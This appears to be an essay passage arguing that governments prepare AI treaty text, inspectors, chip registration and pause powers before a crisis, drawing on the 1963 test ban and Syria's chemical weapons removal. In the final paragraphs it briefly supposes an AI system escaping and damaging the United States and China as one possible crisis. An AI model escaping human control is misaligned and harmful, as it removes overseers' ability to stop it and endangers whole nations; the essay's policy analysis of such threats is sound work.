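Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, notes that it took one world war to produce the League of Nations and another to produce the United Nations. When governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they were unwilling to create or fund an ambitious institution. If only a crisis can change this, people who want strong rules could prepare them before one happens.

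The 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests is a good precedent. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in eleven days that July, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. They could work that quickly because their governments had been discussing a ban since 1958. They also left out underground tests, since they had never agreed on inspections for them.

The response under the Chemical Weapons Convention was even faster in Syria. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus on 21 August 2013. Syria agreed to join the convention within weeks, and inspectors arrived on 1 October. By the following June, Syria's entire declared stockpile had left the country. Without a treaty, a trained inspectorate and agreed methods of destruction, the removal would have taken years. The later attacks show that Syria was not honest, despite acting quickly.

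For AI, preparation would mean drafting the text, training inspectors, registering chips, testing sensors and giving governments the legal power to stop a training run. Aarne and Petrie describe a scenario in which governments respond to a major incident by pausing frontier research and treating every large computing job as dangerous until they have approved it. Governments would install restricted chips first in data centres that only run approved models, then loosen the rules as they learned which work was safe. At the start almost none of the world's chips would have the necessary hardware, so inspectors would have to watch the rest. Developing that hardware in advance would shorten the most dangerous stage.

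The case for preparing is strong because most of this work is cheap and would be useful under many different agreements. But governments could abuse new powers to shut down computers, and a plan written for an escaped AI might be useless in a pandemic engineered with AI's help. Leaders might also treat having a plan as a reason to wait.

The kind of crisis matters more. If an AI system escaped and damaged both the United States and China, they would face a shared threat and have a reason to use the plan. If one of them suddenly pulled far ahead, it would have less reason than ever to sign, and the other might already be considering an attack. Plans for that second situation would need binding commitments from both countries while the lead was still small and neither could be sure who would end up ahead.
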